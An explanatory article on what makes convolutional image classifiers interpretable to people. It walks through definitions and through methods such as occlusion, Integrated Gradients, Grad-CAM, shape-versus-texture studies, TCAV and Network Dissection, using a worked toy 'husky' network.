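# What makes a convolutional image classifier interpretable to people

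## What it means for people to understand an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "husky" or "school bus". For years the standard design was the convolutional neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose settings come from training on labelled photographs. These networks can be very accurate, but no programmer writes the rule that separates one class from another, and a person can't recognise the rule by reading the trained network's settings. Researchers call a network interpretable when people can understand how it works or why it gave a particular output.

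A classifier can give correct answers for the wrong reasons. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) point out that high measured accuracy may come from artifacts in the data, which accuracy figures alone will not reveal. Not every system needs such scrutiny. In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the example of postal code sorting, which people are content to leave to a machine because mistakes have minor consequences or because long use has shown that it works. They argue that scrutiny is needed when people cannot fully state in advance what they want from the system, for instance because no list of dangerous situations would ever be complete.

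### From pixels to a class score

A colour photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. The first layer of a convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across these numbers. At each position it multiplies every weight by the number underneath and adds up the products. For example, a filter with two weights, −1 and +1, side by side, gives 40 over neighbouring pixels of brightness 10 and 50, and 0 over two pixels of brightness 50, so a high result marks where the image jumps from dark to bright. Real filters are larger (3 by 3 is common) and span all three colours.

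Most networks then replace negative results with zero. Each resulting number is an activation, and the whole grid of activations from one filter is a channel. The next layer slides its own filters over these channels, so its activations can depend on combinations of edges. Later layers repeat this process. The network also shrinks the grid, either by moving a filter two steps at a time or by pooling, which keeps the largest or the average value in each small neighbourhood. Each cell of a late layer therefore depends on a much larger part of the photograph than a cell of the first layer.

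Many convolutional networks finish in the same simple way, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, set out in formulas. Write *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*) for the activation of channel *k* at position (*x*, *y*) in the last convolutional layer. The network averages each channel over all positions, a step known as global average pooling, and gets one number *F*ₖ per channel. Every class *c* has its own weight *w*ₖᶜ for each channel, and the class score is

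*S*꜀ = Σₖ *w*ₖᶜ *F*ₖ.

A last formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total over all classes. (Zhou and colleagues write *F*ₖ as a sum over positions where they describe an average. The two differ only by a constant factor, the number of cells in the grid.)

A toy network makes the last steps concrete. Suppose its final layer has only two channels on a 2 by 2 grid, and that some photograph produces these activations:

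| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| Weight for "husky" | 3 | −1 |
| Contribution to the score | 3 | −1 |

The husky score is 3 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 2. If the only other class had a score of 0, the softmax would turn this into a probability of about 0.88 for "husky". Averaging discards position, so the score would still be 2 if the 4 in channel 1 sat in any other cell, or if each of the four cells held a 1.

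All the weights, in the filters and at the end, come from training. The network starts with more or less random weights. It processes a labelled photograph, and a procedure called backpropagation calculates how to shift each weight to make the error a little smaller. This step repeats many times across the training set.

A real network differs from the toy mainly in scale. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, which takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and applies 64 filters of 7 by 7 in its first layer. Its last convolutional layer outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 channels, or about 100,000 activations. The network then averages each channel over the grid and computes scores for 1,000 classes, using one weight per channel and class. Processing one image takes 3.8 billion multiplications and additions. The network also has shortcuts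 that add a block's input to its output, which made very deep networks easier to train.

The main alternative to the convolutional network is now the vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. *You Don't Need Aligned Representations* (Etcibasi and Cinbis, 2026) describes transformers as the usual choice for detecting and outlining objects, generating images and combining vision with language, and convolutional networks as the usual choice when computing power is limited. In classification, the difference in accuracy can be very small. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (Graemer and Di Caprio, 2026) compares both kinds of network, trained under matched conditions to tell cell types apart in microscope images. The best convolutional network reached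 91.35% accuracy and the best transformer 91.27%. Starting with a network already trained on other images made a much larger difference, adding 3.4 points for a convolutional network and 2.7 for a transformer.

Newer convolutional designs have borrowed from transformers while keeping the structure above. The best known, ConvNeXt, is competitive with transformers on large image benchmarks, according to *Pre-training vision models for the classification of alerts from wide-field time-domain surveys* (2025). It still ends in global average pooling, one rescaling step and a layer of class weights, as described in *An updated efficient galaxy morphology classification model based on ConvNeXt encoding* (2025). So the toy network's last steps are still a reasonable small-scale version of current practice.

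### Why knowing every number is not enough

The table contains everything about the toy network's final step, and anyone can use it to recompute the score in a few seconds. But it doesn't show why the network classified this photograph as a husky. Channel 1 might respond to pointed ears, to snow, or to a slanted dark edge that appears in thousands of unrelated pictures. Channel 2 lowers the score, but the table doesn't show whether it represents grass or something nobody has a word for. The numbers also don't help a person guess a new photograph's score without running the network.

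A real network is even harder to understand because it involves far more numbers. A person who did ResNet-50's arithmetic by hand, at one operation a second without sleep, would need about 120 years for one photograph, and would end up with the same class scores that the computer had already printed. Size seems to be only part of the problem, since the toy network is tiny and people still cannot tell what its two channels mean. A separate obstacle seems to be that the numbers do not stand for anything people recognise.

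Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. He found that people rarely if ever expect the complete cause of an event. They pick out one or two causes, and they usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. In Miller's example, a program sorts pictures of arthropods, and someone asks why it labelled one a spider rather than a beetle. "It has eight legs, and beetles have six" is a good answer, even though it leaves out eyes and wings. Miller concludes that extracting and displaying a chain of causes does not necessarily explain anything. A full list of a network's weights and activations, for example, is about as complete a chain of causes as one could get, but it would explain nothing to most people.

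### Four definitions

Doshi-Velez and Kim start from the dictionary and define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". Many later writers build on this wording, but it relies heavily on undefined terms. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". The toy table shows the difficulty. It may well be understandable to an engineer, who works with averages and weights every day, but a dog breeder would learn nothing from it. Both are human, so the definition doesn't settle whether the table is interpretable.

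Miller prefers to define interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", a definition he credits to Biran and Cotton, who surveyed explanation in machine learning. This definition is useful because it makes interpretability a matter of degree and ties understanding to what produced the output. Miller separates an explanation of the cause from a justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good but need not describe how the system reached it. "It has a husky's ears" would justify the toy network's label even if channel 1 responded only to snow. But a decision has many causes, and the definition does not single one out. Here they include the 4 in the top-left cell, the weight of 3 and, further back, the training photographs that shaped the filters. The definition also concerns one decision at a time, so someone could understand the cause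 of this husky label without being able to predict what the network will do with the next picture.

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) give the third definition in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, where a method is interpretable if its users can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". They were studying how to summarise large sets of images with a few typical and untypical examples, and they tried out the definition in a pilot study with three people. Each person answered 21 questions about which of two groups a new image belonged to, after seeing either all the images in the groups or only a selection.

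This definition is useful because an experimenter can check whether a person meets it. The word "efficiently" excludes predictions that take 120 years of arithmetic. Molnar's textbook chapter *Interpretability* gives a looser version, in which a person can "consistently predict the model's result", so someone who did all that arithmetic would qualify. Even under the stricter definition, if a classifier is nearly always right, a person can predict its label by naming the dog in the photograph, without having learned anything about the network. In tests with people, successful prediction is therefore good evidence of understanding only if the experiment is designed to prevent this.

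*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) returns to the first definition. It defines interpretability as "the ability to provide explanations in understandable terms to a human", and treats "explanations" and "understandable terms" as two separate requirements. An explanation should ideally be an if-then rule, or something that people can turn into one. The terms should come from what people know about the task. For images, the survey lists patches of the picture and visual concepts, meaning colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes. It does not include single pixels, which are raw input.

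The toy network shows why it is useful to separate an explanation from the terms it uses. Its husky score is positive exactly when the average of channel 1 is more than a third of the average of channel 2. This short if-then rule holds for every image the network could receive, but it would not help the dog breeder, because "channel 1" is not a term anyone uses to describe dogs.

Kim and colleagues' definition and Zhang and colleagues' definition classify some systems differently. Zhang and colleagues count the Linux source code as interpretable, although it may overwhelm a developer, and they say the same of a very deep decision tree built on understandable inputs. Neither would meet Kim and colleagues' standard, because nobody could efficiently predict what such things will do by working through them in their head. The definitions differ on whether a person must be able to hold the whole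 explanation in their head or only be able to follow any part of it. Zhang and colleagues' position is defensible for an engineer who has weeks to track down a fault, but it looks much weaker for a doctor who has a minute.

### "Interpretability" and "explainability"

The literature also uses the word explainability, and authors disagree on whether it means something different from interpretability. Miller equates the two, and so do Zhang and colleagues. Raj (2025), in *Clarifying Model Transparency*, distinguishes them. Interpretability is a person's grasp of how the whole model works, while explainability is the ability to give reasons for individual outputs after training. Raj's example is a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits. A heatmap can mark the horizontal bar and the diagonal stroke that made the network label one image a 7, without making the network as a whole any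 easier to understand. Montavon and colleagues define the terms differently. For them, an interpretation translates something abstract, such as a class the network has learned, into a form people can make sense of, such as a picture. An explanation is the set of features that contributed to the decision on one example.

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds no consensus in the literature on how interpretability relates to explainability. Some authors treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, others treat explainability as a precondition of interpretability, and the rest use the words interchangeably. Practitioners also disagree. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), which were about language systems rather than images, 7 of 15 participants considered the two terms interchangeable.

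Much of this disagreement seems to be about terminology. Raj uses two words to separate the whole model from a single output, and Montavon and colleagues separate a class from a single example. Those differences are real, but naming them directly is clearer than using two near-synonyms for them. From here on, interpretability means the degree to which people can understand how a model works or why it gave an output. An explanation is anything a person sees or hears about the model that is meant to help them understand this, such as a heatmap, a set of images, a rule or a sentence.

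### What the definitions leave open

None of the four definitions specifies what kind of answer would be enough for someone who wants to know why the toy photograph scored 2 for "husky".

One open question is which *terms*, or variables, an explanation should use. They can be properties of the image ("pale fur at the top left") or variables of the network ("channel 1"). Zhang and colleagues specify the terms most fully, but their list of acceptable terms for images ranges from a colour to an entire scene.

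Explanations also differ in *grain*, or how finely they divide the image or the class. The top-left cell of the toy grid corresponds to roughly a quarter of the photograph, whereas Montavon and colleagues describe heatmaps that can mark either broad regions or the colour components of single pixels.

*Coverage* is how much of the network's behaviour an explanation accounts for: its response to one photograph, its response to everything it labels "husky", or its behaviour as a whole. Doshi-Velez and Kim suspect that the coverage people need depends on their purpose, so that someone justifying a decision needs the reasons behind that decision, while someone looking for bias needs general patterns.

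The last element is the *audience*, the people who have to understand the explanation, with the knowledge and purpose they bring to it. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that expertise and available time probably matter, but the survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) found that published definitions often say no more than "user" or "human". Whether the toy network is interpretable depends almost entirely on the audience. The engineer can already use the table, but the breeder needs somebody to find out what channel 1 responds to.

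## Explanations stated in properties of the image

The dog breeder knows about fur, ears and snow but not about channels, so an explanation she can use has to describe the photograph. The most basic description of a photograph is a list of its pixels. Several methods give each pixel or region a number that measures how much it contributed to the class score. They display these numbers as an attribution map, often called a heatmap or saliency map.

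### Pixels and regions

The most direct way to find out whether part of a picture matters is to cover it up. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and ran the network again at every position, a technique known as occlusion. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, write the value of patch *i* as the resulting drop in the output,

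*R*ᵢ = *S*(*I*) − *S*(*I* with patch *i* hidden),

where *I* is the image and *S* is the class score or probability.

When Zeiler and Fergus moved a square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions but changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face. In a photograph of a car, the channel with the strongest response was activated by text on the bodywork, whereas the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. A region can therefore activate a channel very strongly without having much effect on the label.

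Occlusion does not require access to the inside of the network, but the network must run once for each position of the grey square, and the square adds a new object to the scene. Samek and colleagues warn that the square may create visual artefacts, so some researchers fill the covered area with realistic generated content instead.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, get a value for every pixel in a single backward pass. They start from an easy case. If the class score were just a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of a pixel's weight would show how important that pixel is. A real network is more complicated, but for images very close to a particular photograph *I*₀, a weighted sum is a reasonable approximation:

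*S*(*I*) ≈ *g* · *I* + *b*, with *g* = ∂*S*/∂*I* at *I*₀.

Here *g* is the gradient, which gives the change in the score per unit change in each colour value of each pixel. Backpropagation can calculate it the same way it calculates weight changes during training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels vary. For each pixel, the map shows the largest absolute value of *g* among the three colours.

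The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches this method, but warns that the maps tend to be noisy. Samek and colleagues demonstrated this noise by feeding a network consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" output changed much faster from frame to frame than the output itself.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates another weakness of gradients with the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give *x* no credit, even though the output would be 0 instead of 1 if *x* were 0.

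Their solution, Integrated Gradients, compares the photograph with a baseline *I*′, typically a black image. It brightens the baseline gradually into the photograph, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the total change in each pixel:

IGᵢ = (*I*ᵢ − *I*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*I*′ + *t*(*I* − *I*′))/∂*I*ᵢ d*t*.

In the one-variable example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the path's length of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the values for all pixels add up to the difference between the outputs for the photograph and the baseline. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps.

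The choice of baseline affects which pixels can appear in the map. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the photograph always gets zero, because *I*ᵢ − *I*′ᵢ is zero. A husky's black nose could therefore be missing from the map even if it was decisive.

The choice of path matters too. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the straight line always gives equal credit to inputs with identical roles and values. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that results of this kind fix the type of method and the path in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues also describe a case where a reasonable alternative gives a different answer. In their example, the output is the smaller of two inputs, which both start at 0 and end at 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input that ends at 1, while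 a rule from economics that averages over the orders in which the inputs could change gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". Two heatmaps of the same prediction can therefore differ without either containing a mistake.

Grad-CAM avoids single pixels and works with the channels of a late layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer because they expected it to offer the best compromise between meaningful content and information about position. The method first gives each channel *k* a weight for class *c*, which is the average gradient over the *Z* cells of the grid:

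*α*ₖᶜ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*S*꜀/∂*f*ₖ(*x*, *y*), summed over all positions.

It then adds up the weighted channels at each position and replaces negative totals with zero:

*L*ᶜ(*x*, *y*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖᶜ *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*)).

The toy network's husky score is 3 times the average of channel 1 minus the average of channel 2. Raising any one of the four cells in channel 1 by 1 raises that average by 1/4 and the score by 3/4, so the weight of channel 1 is 3/4. By the same reasoning the weight of channel 2 is −1/4. The map follows from the activations:

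| | 3/4 × channel 1 | −1/4 × channel 2 | Sum | Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

(Selvaraju and colleagues say that in networks of this type the weights equal the class weights, here 3 and −1. Their formula gives a quarter of that, but the factor is the same for every channel and disappears when software rescales the map for display.)

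Software then stretches the small grid over the photograph and colours it. The breeder would see a bright patch at the top left and nothing elsewhere. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because these probably belong to other classes, and because maps that keep them locate the object less well. Removing them also hides the evidence against "husky" in the bottom half.

### Where the evidence is, and what it is

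Suppose the top left of the photograph shows a pointed ear covered in pale fur. The bright patch could come from channel 1 responding to the pale colour, the fine texture of hair, the outline of the ear, or something else. The Grad-CAM map would be the same in each case, because it depends only on the activations and the weights. But the channel's response to other pictures would depend on which feature it detects. A channel that responds to pale colour would probably also respond to a white wall, and one that responds to the outline would respond to a black dog with pointed ears.

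Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their map highlights the cat in a photograph but doesn't show why the network predicted "tiger cat" in particular. They combine it with a finer gradient-based map that brings out the cat's stripes. That helps, but the viewer still has to guess that the network uses the stripes as stripes and not, for example, as patches of orange.

In crowded scenes, people have to guess more about which part of the image led to the label. In *Improving Computer Vision Interpretability*, Scholz, Weidmann and colleagues (2024) applied several explanation methods to a photograph of a protest. They could not tell from the Grad-CAM map whether the label "protest" came from the group of people, their clothing or the flags. Another method, applied to a vision transformer, highlighted a flag and some of the leaves on a tree.

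Location alone is sometimes enough, though. If the bright patch lay on the snow behind the dog, the breeder would know something was wrong, whether the network was using the snow's colour or its texture. In the Pomeranian photograph, it is useful to know whether the evidence was on the dog's face or on the ball, and the heatmap shows it was on the face. So heatmaps are most useful when the competing explanations lie in different places, and much less useful when the explanations overlap, as colour, texture and outline do on a patch of fur.

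### Shape and texture

An experimenter can separate properties that share a location by changing one of them across the whole picture. The best-known experiment of this kind is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). At the time, many researchers believed that convolutional networks recognise objects by assembling edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The rival hypothesis was that surface texture matters more.

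Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images in which the two cues conflict. One has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They showed the images to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The people saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 categories. The analysis kept only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and calculated

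shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People chose the shape in 95.9% of these cases. For ResNet-50 the figure was 22.1%, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. ResNet-50 classified the cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant.

A network of the same design can learn to rely on shape instead of texture. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, its shape bias rose to 81%. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the network trained on ordinary photographs. Training on both kinds of picture, with a final round on ordinary ones, raised accuracy to 76.7%.

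"It goes mainly by texture" is a short explanation in ordinary words that applies to far more than one photograph. It is less clearly correct now than it seemed in 2018. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture rises steadily with the amount of texture in the background of the test images. The 22.1% figure therefore partly reflects how the experimenters made the pictures.

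*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that the pictures are also hard to recognise, as Geirhos and colleagues had already noted. In a study with 88 people, agreement about the texture category was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, they named the shape correctly 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time. Shape bias doesn't reflect how low these figures are because it is a ratio, so a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. On a new set of cleaner images, the networks recognised 46% of shapes and 63% of textures. This shows that they can use both cues, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the shapes and textures came from different object categories.

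Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, weakened one property of an image at a time instead of using conflicting cues, and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept. They weakened texture by smoothing surfaces while preserving strong edges. They weakened shape by cutting the picture into squares and shuffling them, with a 3 by 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape, meaning the contours of parts. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with texture weakened and 83% with overall shape weakened, but only 28% with local shape weakened. Twenty people who saw the same kinds of picture kept 76% with local shape weakened. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern procedure kept 62%, so the reliance on local shape depends heavily on training.

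In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) object that shuffling squares may do more damage than smoothing. They measured damage with a fixed set of hand-designed image statistics. If *J* is the spread of these statistics between categories divided by the spread within them, the damage is 1 − *J*(altered)/*J*(original), which is zero if the categories are as easy to separate as before. They then compared blurring, which weakens texture, with warping, which weakens shape, at equal levels of damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

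This comparison is fairer, but in their own checks, blurring also reduced two measures of shape to 79% and 57% of the original values, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to lost shape. It also isn't obvious that hand-designed statistics measure the information a trained network relies on.

Some of the disagreement seems to come from how texture and shape are defined. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture full of bottles is a "bottle texture" even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of small parts as shape. They also include colour, which the cue-conflict test leaves out, and find that networks trained on medical images depend on it most. "Texture" is a familiar word, but a person told that a network relies on texture could still form the wrong expectation about a given picture if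 they define texture differently.

### Named concepts

The breeder might have a more specific question, such as whether snow counts towards "husky". In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) to test this. The tester collects pictures that show the concept and random pictures that mostly do not, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations in one layer. The tester then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, *v*, is the direction that points from the random side to the concept side.

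A common alternative is to subtract one average from the other, which is easy to do in the toy network. Suppose photographs with snow average 1.4 on channel 1 and 0.4 on channel 2, and other photographs average 0.6 and 1.0. The snow direction is then (0.8, −0.6). The next step is to calculate how quickly the class score rises when the activations move in that direction. This is the directional derivative,

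*D* = ∇*S*꜀ · *v*,

where ∇*S*꜀ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations. In the toy network it consists of the class weights, 3 and −1, so *D* = 3 × 0.8 + (−1) × (−0.6) = 3. Moving a photograph's activations towards snow raises its husky score. The TCAV score summarises this over many photographs of one class:

TCAV = (photographs of the class with *D* > 0) / (all photographs of the class).

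If *D* were positive for 80 of 100 husky photographs, the score would be 0.8. Any two sets of pictures produce some direction, so testers repeat the procedure with different random sets and discard concepts whose scores resemble those of random directions.

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of *D*, so a concept that barely helps in every photograph gets the maximum score of 1. The toy network's score is a weighted sum of its channel averages, so *D* is 3 for every photograph and the TCAV score for snow is 1. For the same reason, every concept gets either 0 or 1 at the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, or of any other network that ends this way. Only earlier layers, where the gradient differs from one photograph to the next, can give scores in between.

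The vector also captures whatever else the example pictures have in common. If most of the snow pictures are bright, the "snow" direction may partly be a brightness direction. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) compared vectors built from whole photographs with vectors built from cut-out segments that show only the concept. The segment vectors were more similar to the activations of new examples, scoring 0.68 against 0.59, where 1 means the same direction. But the new examples were also cut-outs, which probably favoured the segment vectors.

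Unlike TCAV, which examines an existing network, a concept bottleneck model is built to work through named concepts. One part predicts attributes from the image, and a simpler part predicts the answer from those attributes alone. Marcos, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, built such a model to predict how scenic people would find photographs of British landscapes. It detects 102 named attributes and combines them into groups. A group's value is the weighted geometric mean of its members' values, so it is high only if all of them are present. For example, in a group that weights "road" and "mountain" equally, values of 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.9, but 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.3. This lets the model treat a road differently depending on its surroundings. The model performed as well as an ordinary network on photographs from Flickr, but slightly worse on photographs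 from the same source as its training data.

A unit may not detect what its name describes. Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2021), in *Comprehensible Convolutional Neural Networks via Guided Concept Learning*, trained a layer of filters to match phrases from written descriptions of birds. Their network can explain the label "American goldfinch" by listing an orange beak, with a contribution of 0.9, and a black crown, with 0.1. It identified bird species with 80.1% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for the same design trained without the phrases, so using named concepts does not have to reduce accuracy. But only about 84% of the matches between filters and phrases were correct. When they left out a part of the training that helps to tell phrases apart, the filter for "red leg" responded to white patches, because most training pictures with red legs also had white patches. An explanation that cited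 the red leg would therefore have been wrong, even though it was easy to understand.

### Joining concepts to heatmaps

According to Elisha and colleagues, heatmaps show where a network finds its evidence, and concept methods show what that evidence is. Their method, ConEx, tries to do both for an existing convolutional network. The language model GPT-4o suggests phrases for each class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever. An image-segmentation program then looks for the feature each phrase describes in photographs of the class. ConEx keeps a phrase if the program finds the feature in at least 15% of those photographs and the feature meets a threshold for how much of the object it covers.

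For each remaining phrase, ConEx subtracts the average activations of 100 segments that show other concepts from the average of 100 segments that show this one. This gives a weight *v*ₖ for every channel, and the concept's map in a new photograph is

*M*(*x*, *y*) = max(0, Σₖ *v*ₖ *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*)),

apart from some rescaling. This is the Grad-CAM formula with concept weights in place of class weights. With the snow direction from before, the toy photograph gets 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 at the top left and 0 elsewhere.

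So far the map shows only where the concept's direction is active, which may not affect the label. ConEx therefore multiplies the map by an attribution map for the class. It also uses a form of occlusion, blanking out the concept's region and measuring the relative drop in the class probability. The final heatmap is the sum of the concept maps, each weighted by its drop. Averaging over many photographs gives a summary for a whole class, and Elisha and colleagues give "blue eyes" for the Siberian husky as an example of what it can reveal.

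They also tested whether people could recognise the concepts. Each of 58 participants saw photographs with one concept highlighted, along with five candidate concepts from the same class, illustrated with example images. Participants could select up to three candidates or none. They were correct 72.13% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58.47% with ACE and 34.32% with MCD, which both find concepts without starting from words.

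These differences are large, but the percentages are hard to interpret on their own. If any correct selection counted as a success, someone picking three candidates at random would score 60%. The study also did not include ordinary heatmaps, so it did not test whether adding concepts helps people more than a heatmap alone. Participants considered only about 70% of the ConEx concepts recognisable, even though all of them started as English phrases.

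### A property without a name

A network is harder to explain with any of these methods if it relies on something people have no word for. Suppose channel 1 responds to the way a husky's pale cheek markings fade into the darker fur around them. The breeder has seen this hundreds of times and could pick it out immediately, but has never needed a name for it.

A heatmap would still mark the right place, and blurring the picture might show that fine detail matters. ConEx would probably miss the property, because GPT-4o would have to describe it and the segmentation program would have to find it from that description. Such gaps could be common. ConEx kept concepts that covered, on average, only 37% of the object in ImageNet photographs, although the uncovered parts may not matter to the network.

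A concept bottleneck would have no attribute for the markings either. It might then become less accurate, or it might encode the markings in an attribute named for something else, much as the "red leg" filter responded to white patches. The second outcome seems worse for the breeder, because the explanation would name a familiar property when the model was actually responding to the markings.

TCAV works better here because it uses pictures rather than words. The breeder could collect fifty photographs with the markings and fifty without, and the directional derivative would show whether the markings raise the husky score. The explanation could then consist of the example photographs. So a property does not need a name to be used in an explanation, as long as people can recognise it. But someone has to suspect that the property matters before they can collect examples of it.

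People can also fail to recognise the property a network responds to. Samek and colleagues describe changes to an image that make no meaningful visible difference but alter the output dramatically, partly because many tiny effects add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. If shifting each number by one brightness level out of 256 moved the score by just 0.0001 in the same direction, the total change would be about 15 points, far more than the toy network's entire husky score. No one could see the difference, so example photographs would not help. A list of the pixel changes would describe the property exactly but would be no easier to understand than the network's own numbers.

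## Explanations stated in the network's own variables

An engineer could account for the toy network's husky score without describing the photograph. Before removing negative values, Grad-CAM split the score by location, with 3 at the top left and −1/2 in each bottom cell. Splitting it by channel gives +3 for channel 1 and −1 for channel 2. Both sets of values add up to 2. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) calls these methods spatial attribution and channel attribution, and points out that both lose information. Spatial attribution combines everything the network detects at a location into one value, and channel attribution leaves out the location.

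Much of the research on internal variables is about finding out what such channels respond to.

### Labels for single units

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, compared every unit in a layer with a fixed list of concepts. They combined several image collections with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to parts, objects and whole scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept.

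Their method, Network Dissection, runs all the images through the network and finds, for each unit, the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed. It stretches the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image, marks the area above the threshold, and compares it with the area that carries a concept's label. The score is the intersection over union,

IoU = (area in both) / (area in at least one),

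with the areas added up over the images. A unit with a score above 0.04 counts as a detector for the concept. If it passes for several concepts, it gets the label with the highest score.

Suppose a unit's marked area comes to 10,000 pixels, the area labelled "dog" comes to 30,000, and the two share 2,000. The score is 2,000 / 38,000, or about 0.05, which is high enough for the unit to count as a dog detector. Since 80% of its marked area lies outside any dog, "dog detector" means less here than in ordinary speech. The cut-off has to be low because a unit marks only about 0.5% of the total area. If a concept covers 5% of the total area, a unit cannot score above 0.1 even when its marked area lies entirely inside the concept. Zhou and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not how networks ranked against each other.

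These early results showed differences between layers. In AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, 55 of the 57 units that people could interpret in the first layer matched colours or textures. In the fifth layer, 114 of the 194 interpretable units matched objects. The labels were also more reliable in the fifth layer, where raters accepted them in 71% of votes on average, compared with 37% in the first. Training also affected what the units detected. A network trained to colour in grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, since it had never received colour images as input.

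Zhou and colleagues then asked whether there is anything special about units. One can describe a layer just as exactly with mixtures of its units. In the toy network, let

*u* = 0.8 *F*₁ + 0.6 *F*₂ and *v* = −0.6 *F*₁ + 0.8 *F*₂,

where *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the channel averages. The husky score is then 1.8*u* − 2.6*v* for every photograph. In the toy photograph *u* is 1.4 and *v* is 0.2, so the contributions are +2.52 and −0.52 instead of +3 and −1. They still add up to 2, and nothing in the arithmetic favours one pair over the other.

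The experimenters replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of this kind, a change known as a rotation. The number of different concepts that had a detector fell by 80%. After the later layers were retrained, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. So a network's accuracy is a poor guide to whether people can name its variables. The experiment also shows that units are easier to name than random mixtures, but not whether some carefully chosen mixtures would be easier still.

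The method uses a fixed list of concepts, so a unit that responds to something recognisable but not on the list gets a low score, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. A unit that detects the husky's cheek markings, for example, would look meaningless if the list had no label for them. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes later methods that loosen this restriction. Some replace the human labels with a segmentation program or generate a description for each unit. Others combine concepts, either with logic ("cat OR dog") or as a weighted sum ("3 × dog + 2 × cat").

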